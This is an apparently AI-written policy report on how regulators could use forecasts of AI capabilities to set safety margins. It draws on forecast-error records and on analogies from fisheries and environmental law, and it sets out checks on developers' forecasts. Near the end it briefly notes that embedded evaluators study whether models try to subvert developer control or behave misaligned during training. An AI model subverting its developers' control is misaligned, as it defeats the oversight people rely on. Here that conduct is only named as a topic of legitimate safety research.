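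Using more computation when a model is run can also increase what it can do. Suppose a model finds a way into a network in 20 percent of independent attempts, and the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt worked. With ten attempts, the attacker would have an 89 percent chance of getting in at least once. A user can run the attempts in parallel or have a team of agents divide up the work. None of this changes the model's weights, so capability can grow after training ends, as computing gets cheaper and people write better tools. A forecast has to state a budget for each attempt and a test date, or nobody will know which result to compare it with.

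### From a test score to a danger

Even a perfect forecast of a model's score on a hacking test would not show how much damage the model could do. Test designers choose tasks with answers they can check, while a criminal has to pick a target, avoid notice and recover from mistakes. The test may also understate the danger, because a skilled person working with the model can supply abilities it lacks.

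In 2025, a randomized trial by METR found that open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, even while scores on programming tests were rising quickly (AI Futures Project). In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. The two results concern different tools and settings, and people can misjudge their own speed. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled suggests that practical usefulness had caught up with the test scores by late 2026. A regulator that had dismissed those scores because of the 2025 trial would have had to reconsider within about a year.

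The gap is harder to measure in biology, because nobody can run a realistic trial of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported in July that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. That range is wide even though the respondents were judging capabilities that already existed, so more accurate forecasts of the next model's test scores would leave much of the uncertainty.

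In the same study, most of the experts had expected AI to cross a critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it did so in early 2025. This is one of the most worrying errors in the record, because a rule based on their forecasts would have left developers unprepared when the threshold was crossed about five years early.

### Which way the errors lean

The table lists the forecasts that someone can compare with an outcome. "Under" means that the forecast was too low.

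| Forecaster and date | Target | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One model** | | | | |
| OpenAI, during the GPT-4 run | Loss on OpenAI's code | Published as a curve | Close | Little |
| OpenAI, during the GPT-4 run | HumanEval, six groups of problems | Published as a curve | Close on five groups | Over on the easiest |
| Outsider, February 2023 (*Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions*) | GPT-4 on MMLU | 79.4% | 86.4% | Under |
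| **The whole field** | | | | |
| Cotra, 2020 (Astral Codex Ten) | Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | Under |
| Experts and superforecasters, 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Three AI tests and Olympiad gold by mid-2025 | 24.6% and 9.7% average probability | All happened | Under |
| Survey, around the start of 2025 (Epoch AI) | SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Over |
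| Same survey | Cybench | 62% | 82% | Under |
| Same survey | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Under |
| Same survey | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Little |
| Same survey | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | Little |
| Pimpale and colleagues, early 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | Over |
| Same team | Cybench | 66% | 82% | Under |
| Same team | RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | Under |
| AI 2027, April 2025 (AI Futures Project) | SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Over |
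| Cotra, January 2026 (Planned Obsolescence) | Ten milestones during 2026 | 80% or 20% chance each | 30–50% faster by August | Under |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Probably under |

Under-forecasts are more common than over-forecasts, and the largest errors are under-forecasts. The rows aren't independent, though. Two groups missed the same jump on Cybench in the same year, and three over-forecast performance on SWE-Bench Verified.

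All the scores that fell short of a forecast came from programming tests on which models were already doing well. Forecasters may have assumed that scores could reach 100 percent, as Pimpale and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Verified, when some problems were faulty or unusually hard. These errors would seldom matter to a rule with a threshold of, say, 60 percent, because the forecast and the outcome are both well above it. The Cybench errors could matter a great deal, because both forecasts would have put the best models below a threshold of 70 percent, when the actual score was 12 points above it.

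There are too few forecasts for single models to show whether they tend to be too high or too low. The developer's forecast was close where it could measure small models well, and the outsider's was too low. Forecasts for the whole field don't establish what a developer would submit to a regulator either. Company leaders have tended to expect slightly too much, but a developer facing a threshold has a reason to forecast low.

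There is still reason to expect forecasts based on pre-training to be too low, because most of what they leave out raises scores. Post-training, tools and extra computation all add to what the pre-trained model can do, and people keep improving the tools and buying more computation after the developer files its forecast. A developer can, however, lower a model's score for a dangerous capability, for example by removing texts about viruses from the training data.

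## How much error each kind of rule can tolerate

If a developer forecasts that its model will score 10 on a hacking test, the forecast can be 20 points too low and the model will still be below a threshold of 50. If the forecast is 48, an error of 3 points is enough to miss a model that crosses the threshold. The accuracy a rule needs therefore depends on how close forecasts come to the threshold and on the consequences of forecasting too high or too low.

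### From forecast error to a cutoff

Suppose a rule covers models that reach a threshold on some test, and exempts a training run if its forecast is low enough. Four numbers determine what counts as low enough:

- *T* is the threshold score.
- *m* is the developer's forecast.
- *b* is the bias, the number of points by which finished models exceed such forecasts on average.
- *σ* (sigma) is the spread of the errors that remain after correcting for the bias, measured as a standard deviation. About two-thirds of these errors are smaller than *σ*.

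If the remaining errors follow a normal, or bell-shaped, curve, the chance that the model reaches the threshold is:

Φ((m + b − T) / σ)

The regulator adds the bias to the forecast to get its best estimate of the score, then measures the distance from that estimate to the threshold in units of σ. The function Φ converts this distance into a probability. If the best estimate is at the threshold, the probability is 50 percent.

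The regulator also has to decide how large a chance it will accept, which the formula below calls α (alpha). For each α there is a number *z* such that an error exceeds *z* times σ with probability α. The best estimate must be at least that far below the threshold, so the rule can exempt a run only if:

m ≤ T − b − zσ

The last term is the safety margin. For a threshold of 50 and an accepted chance of 5 percent, *z* is 1.645:

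| Spread (σ) | Bias (b) | Calculation | Highest exempt forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 50 − 0 − 4.9 | 45.1 |
| 13 | 0 | 50 − 0 − 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 50 − 13 − 4.9 | 32.1 |

These values are illustrative. For a normal curve, σ is about 1.25 times the average miss, so a σ of 3 means an average miss of 2.4 points, close to the best results on familiar benchmarks. A σ of 13 means an average miss of about 10 points, similar to that of the hint method on GSM8K without repeat runs.

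The formula also gives the accuracy a particular forecast needs. A forecast of 40 is 10 points below the threshold, so with no bias it supports an exemption only if σ is below 10 ÷ 1.645, or about 6.1.

A bias of 13 and a spread of 13 lead to similar cutoffs, but only if the regulator knows about the bias. If it wrongly assumed the forecasts were unbiased, it would exempt models with forecasts of up to 45.1, and a model with a forecast of 45.1 would have a 99.6 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

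Errors from different stages also combine. Suppose a developer can forecast the pre-trained model's score with a σ of 3, but post-training and elicitation add an independent error with a σ of 12. The total σ is √(3² + 12²), or 12.4. A perfect forecast of the pre-trained model's score would reduce that only to 12. Better scaling laws won't help a regulator much until developers can also predict what post-training will add, or commit to a post-training plan.

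Engineers use the same calculation to decide whether a product meets a specification. JCGM (2012), a guide from an international committee on measurement, calls the margin a guard band. With a wider band, inspectors accept fewer faulty items but reject more good ones.

### Rare surprises and short records

The normal curve makes very large errors extremely unlikely, which may be wrong for AI. Suppose that σ is 3 for 95 runs in 100, but that in the other five a new post-training method raises it to 20. For a forecast of 45.1, the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 5 percent to 6.8 percent. For a forecast of 40, it rises from 0.04 percent to 1.6 percent, almost 40 times as high. A regulator that accepts a 5 percent risk can nearly ignore these fat tails, as statisticians call them, but they matter a great deal to one that accepts only a one-in-a-thousand risk.

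A short record causes a similar problem, because a regulator with only a few past forecasts doesn't know σ. JCGM recommends a different curve, the t-distribution, when there are few observations. Suppose a developer's last five forecasts had no bias on average and a spread of 3:

| Accepted chance | Cutoff if σ is known to be 3 | Cutoff from five past forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.1 | 43.0 |
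| 1% | 43.0 | 37.7 |
| 0.1% | 40.7 | 26.4 |

With a spread of 13 in those five forecasts, the cutoff for a 1 percent risk would fall below zero, and the regulator couldn't exempt anyone. The t-distribution allows for not knowing σ, but it still assumes the next run will resemble the last five.

### Margins in fishing and water law

American fisheries managers already set limits with a formula of this kind. On the West Coast, scientists estimate the largest catch that a fish stock can support without overfishing. Managers choose an acceptable probability, called P*, of exceeding the true limit. They then reduce the permitted catch based on P* and how uncertain the estimate is.

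Ralston, Punt and colleagues measured that uncertainty in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (2011) by comparing repeated assessments of 17 species. The uncertainty reported within a single assessment averaged 18 percent of the estimated stock, but the variation between assessments of the same stock was 37 percent because scientists changed their models, assumptions and data. Across fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting, estimates of the 1985 spawning stock ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million metric tons. An AI developer that fits one curve and reports the uncertainty around it would probably understate its error in the same way, because another curve could have given a different forecast.

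When managers accept a 40 percent chance of overfishing (a P* of 40 percent), the formula cuts the catch by 9 percent. If they accepted only a 5 percent chance, it would cut the catch by about 45 percent. Managers can accept a high risk because they can correct a mistake by lowering the next catch, but a later correction can't recover a stolen model.

The managers assume more error when they know less. *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management* (Privitera-Johnson and Punt, 2019) reports that the managers double the assumed uncertainty for stocks with limited data and quadruple it for the worst-documented ones. At a P* of 40 percent, this cuts the catch by about 17 and 31 percent respectively. Privitera-Johnson and Punt also measured how much projected catch limits varied between assessments, and got larger values than the one then in use. According to the federal fisheries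 service (NMFS, 2019), the managers have since raised their figures and now increase them with each year after an assessment. A regulator could likewise widen the margin for a capability forecast as time passes after the model's release, since developers have more time to improve post-training.

The accepted probability doesn't describe all the risk. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* makes this point about P*. Two runs could each have a 5 percent chance of crossing a threshold of 50. A model that crosses it will exceed it by about 1 point on average if σ is 3, but by more than 5 points if σ is 13. The run with the larger σ is riskier if danger rises quickly above the threshold.

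Water law is less specific about the size of the margin. The Clean Water Act, as quoted in a ruling on Justia, requires pollution limits to include a margin of safety for "any lack of knowledge" about how discharges affect water quality. In a case about phosphorus in drinking water reservoirs, a federal court accepted a 10 percent margin because the model behind the limit was closely calibrated, according to Environmental Law Reporter (2002). The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency says the margin reduces how much pollution sources may discharge. Polluters therefore have a reason to want better predictions, as AI developers would if regulators allowed a smaller margin for a good forecasting record.

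The European code of practice is closer to the water law than to the fishing formula. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers to choose an appropriate margin, considering factors such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", but doesn't specify how to convert that accuracy into a margin in points. The formula above could do this once enough forecasts exist.

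### How much risk to accept

The accepted chance of 5 percent has been arbitrary so far. Weather forecasters have a way of choosing it that goes back at least to Anders Ångström in 1922, and that Allan Murphy developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes someone who can pay a cost *C* for protection or risk a loss *L* if bad weather comes. If the chance of bad weather is *q*, protection costs *C*, and doing without it costs *qL* on average. Protection is therefore cheaper whenever:

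C / L < q

If gritting a road costs an eighth of the loss from leaving it icy, the road authority should send out the trucks when the chance of ice exceeds 12.5 percent, even if ice is still unlikely. That cost-to-loss ratio comes from one study of winter roads. Richardson cites ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.03 for raisin growers, who dry their fruit outdoors.

For an AI rule, α is the cost of precautions divided by the loss they would avert if the model crossed the capability threshold. Exempting a training run is cheaper than taking precautions only if the run's chance of crossing the threshold is below α. If extra testing costs $4 million and would avert $400 million in expected harm from a model above the threshold, α is 1 percent, so the regulator should exempt only runs with less than a 1 percent chance of crossing it.

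*L* should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent. If the tests would catch only half the dangerous models, they would avert $200 million on average, and α would double to 2 percent. Richardson's version of the rule allows for such partial protection and for risk aversion, which leads people to pay for protection at a lower probability of harm.

*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives the example of a hazard that occurs on one day in 30 and causes a loss ten times the cost of protection. The average loss is lowest when the forecaster gives false alarms on 8 percent of the harmless days, but the loss in an unusually bad month is lowest when that rate is 23 percent. Similarly, a government that most wants to avoid a catastrophe should accept more unnecessary precautions than one that wants to minimize its average losses.

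Nobody knows *L* for a dangerous AI model, and estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. Accurate forecasts make it easier for people who disagree about the danger to agree on a rule, because the cutoff then depends less on α. Lowering α from 1 percent to 0.1 percent moves the cutoff by 2.3 points if σ is 3, but by about 10 points if σ is 13.

### Beating a compute threshold

A forecast also has to improve on what the regulator could do without it. Richardson compares the results of using a weather forecast with those of a user who knows only how often the event happens, and therefore always takes precautions or never does. If using the forecast gives worse results, the European weather centre ECMWF advises users to go back to the simpler strategy.

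For AI, the simpler strategy is to apply the precaution to every run above a compute threshold. Suppose 100 planned runs exceed it, and ten of them will produce models above the capability threshold. A forecasting rule exempts 60 of the runs, and one of these turns out to be dangerous. With testing at $4 million a run and a loss of $400 million from a missed model, the two approaches cost:

- Test all 100 runs: 100 × 4 = $400 million
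- Test 40 runs and miss one dangerous model: (40 × 4) + 400 = $560 million

The forecasts were right about 59 of the 60 exempt runs, or 98 percent, yet using them made the rule worse. If the precaution cost $20 million a run instead, applying it to every run would cost $2 billion, while the forecasting rule would cost $1.2 billion. With these forecasts, exempting runs saves money only if the precaution costs more than about $6.7 million a run.

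When precautions are cheap, using forecasts to decide when to require them saves little money. This weakens the case for using forecasts as triggers, even though triggers can tolerate inaccurate forecasts. Heim and Koessler think that crude measures of risk should lead to cheap, provisional requirements, and that better measures can support expensive, definitive ones.

The comparison changes as more harmless models exceed the compute threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter assumed that it would apply to about five to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. If 1,000 runs exceeded a threshold and forecasts exempted 900 of them, one of them wrongly, the exemptions would save $3.6 billion in testing at the cost of $400 million in harm. The regulator could instead raise the compute threshold, so forecasts would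 also have to do better than that.

A developer should file a range of probabilities instead of a single number, because different precautions call for different cutoffs. Richardson found that yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead helped only users whose ratio of cost to loss was between about 0.2 and 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at a different level of risk.

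### What each job requires

The table applies the formula to the three uses of a forecast in a rule, again with invented costs, a threshold of 50 and no bias. Each loss is the harm that the precaution would avert if the model crossed the threshold. The last column compares a σ of 13 with a σ of 3 for a run with a forecast of 40.

| Job | Cost of precaution | Loss averted | Accepted chance | Cutoff, σ = 3 | Cutoff, σ = 13 | Average extra cost of the larger error |
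|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger testing | $4 million | $400 million | 1% | 43.0 | 19.8 | $3 million |
| Require tighter security | $20 million | $400 million | 5% | 45.1 | 28.6 | $15 million |
| Refuse permission, large loss | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | $220 million |
| Refuse permission, catastrophic loss | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1% | 40.7 | 9.8 | $350 million |

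In the second row, a model with a forecast of 40 has a 22 percent chance of crossing the threshold if σ is 13, so the regulator requires tighter security. The developer spends $20 million unnecessarily in the other 78 percent of cases, an average waste of about $15.6 million. If σ is 3, the regulator can exempt the run, and the expected harm from a mistake is less than $0.2 million.

A trigger can tolerate large errors because the regulator can make up for them with a wide margin. At worst, the regulator tests everyone, and poor forecasts cost no more than $4 million a run. This works only if the regulator knows roughly how poor the forecasts are and has enough staff to test properly, since inspectors examining hundreds of harmless models may miss the dangerous one. The European chapter's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

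Conditions require better forecasts because they burden developers more. In the example, a σ above about 6 would put a forecast of 40 over the cutoff. The harm from forecasting too high is still limited, because the regulator can lift the condition after testing the finished model, as Heim and Koessler recommend for precautions that prove unnecessary. Forecasting too low is more serious, since a thief could copy the weights before the tests reveal the mistake. A security rule should therefore set a wide safety margin before training and provide a quick way to relax the requirements afterward.

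Permission requires the most accuracy because errors in either direction can have serious consequences. In the third row, the accepted chance is 50 percent, so *z* is zero and there is no margin. With a σ of 13, a forecast of 40 has a 22 percent chance of being dangerously low, and a forecast of 60 has the same chance of being needlessly high. Moving the cutoff would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

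In the fourth row, the possible loss is so large that the regulator needs a margin of 40 points if σ is 13. That would stop almost every run by a leading developer. The decision on a run with a forecast of 30 would then depend mostly on whether officials believed the third row or the fourth, and hardly at all on the forecast. Even with a σ of 3, five past forecasts would support exempting only runs with forecasts up to 26.4 at this level of risk.

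Refusals also leave forecasts untested, as they did at the wind farm sites near Gibraltar, so the regulator would learn about forecasts that were too low but see few of those that were too high. A short delay for another small training run would often be better than a refusal, because it costs less and may reduce σ.

If these costs are roughly right, a reasonable standard would allow a σ of 13 for a trigger, about 6 or less for conditions when the forecast is 10 points below the threshold, and about 3 for permission. For permission, the regulator would also need evidence that errors much larger than 3σ are extremely rare. The best forecasts so far approach a σ of 3 on ordinary benchmarks, but no developer has published a comparable record for dangerous capabilities after post-training.

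### Relying on robustness instead

Some critics think governments ask for predictions too readily. *Prediction in science and policy* (Sarewitz and Pielke, 1999) argues that people can often reduce harm without an accurate forecast. Engineers can't predict the day of an earthquake, but they know where earthquakes happen and can design buildings there to survive them. Better planning can also reduce hurricane damage without better forecasts.

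Sarewitz and Pielke also worry that politicians can put off an unpopular decision while they wait for more research, and that money for predictive models may come at the expense of monitoring. Companies with a lot at stake can also influence a model's assumptions, which outsiders rarely understand well enough to challenge. These objections apply to capability forecasts. A legislature could spend years waiting for an accurate forecast of hacking ability when it could have required strong security for every large training run.

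Ascher replies in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making* that officials can't avoid forecasting. Even if they plan to monitor the results and change course, they have to predict what each option will do, or the change may make things worse. They must also judge beforehand whether an experiment could cause unacceptable harm. Engineers who strengthen buildings still need to estimate how hard the ground will shake. A regulator that requires strong security for every large run still has to predict which attackers will want the weights and how large a run has to be to matter.

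Ascher is right that some prediction is unavoidable, but it can be much less precise than a forecast of one model's test score. When a precaution is cheap enough to apply to everyone, Sarewitz and Pielke's approach is better, as the compute example shows. It works less well for expensive precautions, and a licensing authority must approve some runs and refuse others, so it can't treat them all alike. Sarewitz and Pielke accept that short-range forecasts of particular events, such as floods and hurricanes, have proved useful. A forecast of a training run that ends in a few months is more like these than like a climate forecast.

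### Which environmental findings carry over

The main advantage AI forecasters have over environmental ones is that they can check their forecasts sooner. Ascher considers long time horizons the biggest obstacle to weeding out bad methods of environmental forecasting. Acid can take decades to reach a stream below a mine, whereas a developer can test its model within months of making a forecast. Developers can also repeat a small training run to see how much the result varies by chance, which isn't possible with a project like a dam.

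Large runs are much scarcer. To be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of exempt models cross a threshold, a regulator would need to see 59 exempt runs in a row without a crossing. Ten developers with two exempt runs a year each would take about three years to complete that many. To lower the limit from 5 percent to 1 percent, the regulator would need 299 runs, which would take about 15 years.

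A regulator can learn how accurate the forecasts are more quickly by recording the size of each error. Twenty forecasts with a measured spread of 3 would suggest that the true σ is between about 2.3 and 4.4. But this assumes that errors larger than any on record follow a normal curve, which is risky because the real distribution may have fat tails.

Even this evidence is less useful when methods change. Ascher points out that a forecasting method may work well in one period and badly in the next, and that its past success may not carry over once forecasters revise it. AI developers could change both their forecasting and training methods over three years. Secrecy adds to the problem because each company sees only its own errors, whereas Kuipers and colleagues could combine public records from 25 mines.

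The accuracy rates from environmental audits describe predictions about fish, traffic and jobs, so they don't apply to AI and can't be used to set σ for a hacking test. The audits' findings about vague predictions are still relevant, because the formula needs a numerical forecast and a measured error.

The evidence about incentives from the American mines probably applies here too, since it concerns how people behave when their project depends on a forecast. Bias measured while forecasts only trigger testing may therefore understate the bias once forecasts decide whether a run goes ahead. The Marin project, for example, had nothing to gain from a low number when it published its forecasts. A regulator that began using forecasts to decide whether to permit runs would have to measure *b* again, and use a wider margin until it had.

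## Checking a forecast before training begins

Before a training run, a regulator can check whether a capability forecast is specific enough for a later result to contradict it, and whether its method worked on earlier models. Nobody can know at that point whether the forecast is right.

### What the developer writes down

Culhane's six elements of an ideal environmental prediction suit capability forecasts too. They include a number, a date and a probability. But a developer also has to state how it plans to post-train the model and elicit its capabilities, since either can change the score.

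The table sets an invented checkable forecast beside a vague one.

| What to state | Checkable entry | Vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| Test and version | Network intrusion test, version 3.1; 300 exercises; the score is the share completed | "Cybersecurity" |
| Elicitation | Command line and Python interpreter; ten attempts per exercise; $50 of computing per attempt; two engineers improve the prompts and tools for four weeks | "Rigorous evaluation" |
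| Planned training | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, then up to 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning on programming problems but not hacking exercises | "Standard post-training" |
| When to judge it | After post-training and before any internal use | "In due course" |
| Forecast | 48 percent; an 80 percent chance of 40 to 56; a 7 percent chance of 60 or more | "Some improvement, but no significant increase in risk" |

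No score could contradict the vague entry. A model that completed 49 percent of the exercises might show some improvement, and if it completed 90 percent, the developer could say that its safeguards kept the risk from rising significantly. Similarly, EIANZ says that environmental consultants' reports still tend to avoid expressing uncertainty, possibly because the writers want to look confident and avoid challenge.

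A precise forecast also helps with a disagreement among AI evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify or falsify developers' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra objects that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to check this way, and wants investigators to produce and publish more evidence instead. A precise forecast can be falsified, but a developer can write one only for a danger that somebody has designed a test for.

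The most useful number in the table for a regulator with a threshold of 60 is the 7 percent chance that the model will exceed it. If the regulator accepts at most a 5 percent chance of missing a model above the threshold, the rule covers this run, even though the central forecast is 12 points below the threshold.

The number of exercises matters because a short test gives noisy scores. If the exercises are independent samples from a larger set of similar ones, a model that could complete 48 percent of the larger set will get a score with a standard deviation of:

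√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 300) = 0.029, or 2.9 points

A test with 40 exercises would have an error of 7.9 points, so a licensing rule that requires a total error of about 3 points couldn't use it, however good the forecast was.

The regulator would want to keep the exercises secret so that developers couldn't train on them. But a developer needs its small models' scores to make the forecast. The regulator could run the small models on the exercises itself and return only the scores.

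Training plans also change. A developer that decided to add hacking exercises to the reinforcement learning would have to file an amended forecast before that stage began, and the regulator would keep both versions. Otherwise the developer could blame any error in its forecast on a change of plan.

### Depositing the forecast

In the simplest check, the developer files its forecast with the regulator before the run starts, and the regulator records the time. This stops the developer from changing the forecast after seeing how training is going. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 would have failed this check because the company made them after the run began.

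In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) argues that companies already have this kind of information, since a frontier run takes a lot of planning, and that documenting it would add only a small fraction to the cost of the run.

The regulator should hold the full text of the forecast and accept only one forecast per training run. A developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. But then it could publish hashes of ten different forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true.

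A developer could also train for a month, call it an experiment, and file the forecast once it knew how fast the loss was falling. To prevent this, the law would have to define when a run starts. It could set the start at the point when the developer has used more than some small amount of compute to train weights that the final model will inherit.

### Disclosing the small runs

A deposited forecast may still be a convenient guess. As the next check, the developer would have to disclose the small runs behind the forecast, with their settings, losses and test scores, as well as the code that fits the curve and a list of the runs it left out.

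This would expose a developer that chose the most convenient of several plausible curves. In the earlier invented example, three assumptions about the lowest possible loss gave forecasts of 67, 73 and 77 percent. A regulator that saw only the 67 wouldn't know about the other two. EIANZ recommends testing the sensitivity of environmental models by changing their assumptions to see how far the prediction moves. A regulator with the results of the small runs could do the same.

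Belfield suggests a simpler comparison, in which the run's expected length, compute, dataset size and capability should be roughly consistent with one another under scaling laws. Suppose a developer reports a model with one trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. Training it would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. If the developer has reserved 50,000 chips for 70 days, enough for 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of the reserved compute is unexplained. It might be for extensive post-training, in which case the forecast should say so. This comparison can reveal a missing part of the plan, but it can't show that the developer has chosen the wrong curve for converting loss into a score.

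Disclosing small runs is riskier for a developer than making a deposit, because developers use these runs to compare designs and data mixtures, and a competitor could learn a lot from them. A developer could evade the check by leaving out runs that point to a higher score. Inspectors could compare the developer's list of runs with the scheduling records for its chips, although they might have to sort through thousands of unrelated experiments.

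### Repeating the extrapolation

A second team could then make its own forecast from the same small runs, without seeing the developer's number. It would catch programming mistakes, and the gap between the two forecasts would show how much depends on judgment. Suppose the developer forecasts 48 and the second team 57. Two numbers give only a rough estimate of the spread, but here it is 9 ÷ √2, or about 6.4 points. If the other errors have a spread of 3 points, the total is:

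√(3² + 6.4²) ≈ 7.1

That is too large to exempt a forecast 10 points below the threshold at a 5 percent risk.

Checking a forecast might take a few specialists several weeks, and most people with the right skills work for developers. Retraining the small models would cost more. A reference model with a hundredth of the main run's compute would cost about $5 million if the main run cost $500 million.

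The developer could evade this check by choosing a friendly team or handing over incomplete data. Even an honest second team may share the developer's mistaken assumptions. At Tarifa, a second team could have counted the birds again without error and still wrongly predicted which wind farms would kill the most.

### Back-testing on earlier models

Back-testing can reveal mistaken assumptions in a forecasting method. The developer applies the method to its earlier models, using only what it knew before training each one, and compares the forecasts with the models' actual scores. This would catch a method that fits small models well but predicts large ones badly, or one whose forecasts are regularly too low.

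Developers have few earlier models, so the test is weak. Suppose a good method's 80 percent ranges contain the true score 80 percent of the time, while a bad method's ranges contain it only half the time. A regulator has results for five models and rejects any method that gets two or fewer right. If the results are independent:

- It wrongly rejects the good method about 6 percent of the time.
- It catches the bad method only 50 percent of the time.

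Back-testing takes little compute compared with training, but the developer has to keep the old weights and run the current test on them with the planned elicitation. The developer could evade the check by adjusting its forecasting method until the past forecasts look accurate. The regulator should therefore choose which models to include and, where possible, make the developer commit to a method before it tests its newest model. Even then, results from older models may be of little help in predicting the effects of a new kind of post-training.

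### Commissioning an outside forecast

For the last check, the regulator commissions a forecast from people who know the planned compute, data and post-training but don't use the developer's method. They might start from how far off earlier forecasts were. They could catch an assumption that everyone at the company shares, or a suspiciously low number.

Outsiders have also made large errors, such as forecasting a hacking score 20 points too low in 2025. A big gap between the two forecasts is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that the developer is wrong. The forecasters' fees would be small next to the cost of a training run, but the developer would have to trust more people with its plans. It could evade the check by telling the forecasters little about post-training, or by saying truthfully that it hadn't decided yet. The regulator could then ask for a forecast under the most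 ambitious plan the developer was considering.

A rule that only triggers testing might need only a deposit and a quick comparison of the inputs. A licensing authority would need all five checks because it has the least room for error and gives developers the strongest reason to forecast low.

### Review in environmental law

Environmental law has several ways to check predictions before a decision. The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, an independent body, has advised on impact statements since 1987. For each review, it assembles a panel of experts to check whether the statement contains the information officials need. The commission publishes the panel's opinion, but officials still make the decision.

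Some countries regulate the consultants who write the statements. India requires them to be accredited. American agencies have often chosen and supervised the consultant while the applicant paid, which keeps the applicant from picking the most agreeable one. Public comment brings in people who know the place, as well as other agencies with relevant expertise.

The evidence that review makes statements more complete is stronger than the evidence that it makes predictions more accurate. The Dutch commission has often found important information missing, which companies can then add before officials decide. But the statements for the American mines that broke water standards had also gone through public comment, and an agency can ignore a reviewer who is right, as the Army Corps of Engineers did. None of the audits compared reviewed predictions with unreviewed ones, so review may have prevented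 errors that the audits didn't count.

An AI regulator should ask reviewers to recalculate the forecast as well as look for gaps in it. If a reviewer's number is higher, the developer should have to respond in writing, and officials should have to explain any decision to accept the lower one.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders already have the kind of access such a reviewer would need. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

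In principle, this access could extend to plans for training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that embedded evaluators help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how the company builds its models. But the announced work mostly involves assessing risks and checking safety commitments, and doesn't appear to require a forecast for each planned run.

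According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted evidence.

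An earlier review had no redactions, although its terms were stricter. Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But the reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal.

A reviewer with more access can disagree with a company about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That disagreement was about existing models, and reviewers are likely to disagree more about a model that nobody has trained yet.

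OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The initial work concerns "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
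- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training runs.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of alignment after post-training.

These projects all rely on models or records that already exist, so none of them checks a forecast for a training run that hasn't started.

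OpenAI also controls much of the access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is taking no payment. According to terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the access OpenAI promised.

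### What a regulator would need

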